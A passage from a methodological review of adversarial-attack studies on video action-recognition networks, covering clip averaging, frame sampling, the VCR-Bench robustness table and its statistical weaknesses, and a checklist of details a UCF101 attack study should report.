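An average UCF101 video has eleven C3D clips, whose scores are averaged to classify the video. If the correct class leads by 0.85 on each unaltered clip and a wrong class leads by 0.85 on each altered clip, the attacker has to alter six clips to change the video's label. If the wrong class leads by only 0.1 on each altered clip, the attacker has to alter ten. An untargeted attack may also push different clips towards different wrong classes, so that their scores don't combine in favour of one class.

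When Inkawhich and colleagues attacked whole videos, the results resembled those for single stacks, so averaging offered little protection against an attacker who could alter every stack. Averaging may protect better against an attacker who can alter only part of the video.

How a study samples frames also matters. The 2021 reinforcement-learning attack uses 16 frames spread evenly over each video instead of 16 consecutive frames. In an average video of 180 frames, these span about seven seconds, and the attacker can fool the network by altering at most 9% of the frames.

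For the temporal translation tests, Wei, Chen and colleagues took a random run of 64 consecutive frames and kept every second one. An attack on these 32 frames leaves the other 32 unaltered, so a clip that started one frame later would contain almost only unaltered frames. The success rate therefore applies to one choice of frames. An attacker who doesn't know which frames the classifier will use has to alter more of the video.

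Some videos are also too short for a 64-frame input, and UCF101's shortest, at about 27 frames, is too short even for a 32-frame one. Researchers have to repeat frames, add blank ones or leave such videos out. If they repeat frames, an attacker who perturbs the finished input can change each copy of a frame differently. No 27-frame file could produce that input, because changing a frame in the file changes every copy in the same way.

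### VCR-Bench

Plinskiy and colleagues built VCR-Bench to remove such differences between studies. For every network, the software uses the same procedure to load videos, sample clips, run attacks and defences, and combine the clip scores into one label per video. It includes 30 networks, 14 attacks and 10 defences, and records the settings and results of each run.

The main experiments use a fixed set of 100 randomly selected Kinetics-400 videos and random seed 42. White-box attacks have a budget of 8 levels. Iterative attacks take 20 steps in the white-box setting and 200 in the black-box one. The table lists each network's average over all attacks, ordered by robust accuracy.

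| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | 79.96% | 49.50% | 40.38% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.12% | 66.02% | 28.59% |
| TSM | 63.09% | 54.91% | 28.45% |
| Video Swin | 74.77% | 62.03% | 28.39% |
| TSN | 67.84% | 58.41% | 28.21% |
| ONE-PEACE | 71.09% | 60.66% | 27.96% |
| UniFormerV2 | 86.73% | 68.89% | 26.98% |
| ILA | 79.64% | 66.17% | 26.95% |
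| TimeSformer | 75.18% | 66.06% | 25.52% |
| TPN | 63.12% | 59.63% | 25.48% |
| MViTv2 | 75.66% | 67.57% | 24.54% |
| UniFormer | 76.51% | 68.37% | 24.20% |
| VideoMAE | 76.70% | 69.06% | 23.73% |
| TSM with non-local blocks | 62.64% | 64.22% | 22.41% |
| AMD | 77.75% | 72.55% | 21.34% |
| C2D | 66.93% | 69.21% | 20.61% |
| TANet | 60.55% | 67.03% | 19.96% |
| ActionCLIP | 66.91% | 72.38% | 18.48% |
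| R(2+1)D | 46.96% | 76.92% | 10.84% |

R(2+1)D, the table's clearest example of a 3D convolutional network, comes last in all three columns. Its low clean accuracy explains only part of its low robust accuracy. With a clean accuracy of 75% and the same attack success rate, its robust accuracy would be 17.3%, still the lowest in the table.

Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that robustness depends more on how a network combines evidence over time than on whether it is a convolutional network or a transformer. The table is weak evidence for this because the networks also differ in size and pretraining, and many of their scores are close. For a single attack on 100 videos, a robust accuracy of 28% has a 95% interval from 20% to 37%. Eleven networks lie between 24% and 29%, so their order could easily change with another hundred videos, though TAdaFormer's lead looks more substantial.

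The averages also don't show how much the attacks differ. In the benchmark's separate comparison of seven attacks without a defence, robust accuracy across all networks ranges from 3.8% to 67.0%, with a mean of about 24%. Two attacks that hardly work account for four fifths of that mean. If the model table averages over the same attacks, a network's rank depends heavily on how it does against those two.

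R(2+1)D's clean accuracy of 46.96% is puzzling. Accuracy on a hundred videos is always a whole percentage, so the figure must combine runs with different clean accuracies. With the same videos and settings, every run should have had the same clean accuracy.

VCR-Bench's software supports UCF101 and includes C3D and I3D, the models usually attacked on that dataset. But Plinskiy and colleagues report results only for Kinetics-400, and their results table includes neither model.

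### The minimum a UCF101 study should report

Most of the problems in this section cost little to fix. A study should give at least:

- the split, and for any division other than the official ones, whether it keeps groups together
- the file names of the test videos and the rule for choosing them
- the exact architecture, its pretraining, and its clean accuracy on the full test set
- the number of videos labelled correctly before the attack and the number still correct afterwards, for each attack and budget
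- the norm, the budget in pixel levels, the step size, and the number of steps or queries
- the number and spacing of input frames, the treatment of short videos, and whether the score is for one clip or the whole video
- the wrong label for each successful untargeted attack, and the desired label for each targeted one
- a confidence interval that treats videos from the same group as related
- the outcome for every video, so that others can run paired tests against new methods

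A study that can't attack all 3,783 videos could take one from each test group, so that no two would share a source. If there are 707 groups, the margin of error at a success rate of 90% would be about 2 percentage points, compared with about 6 for one video per class.
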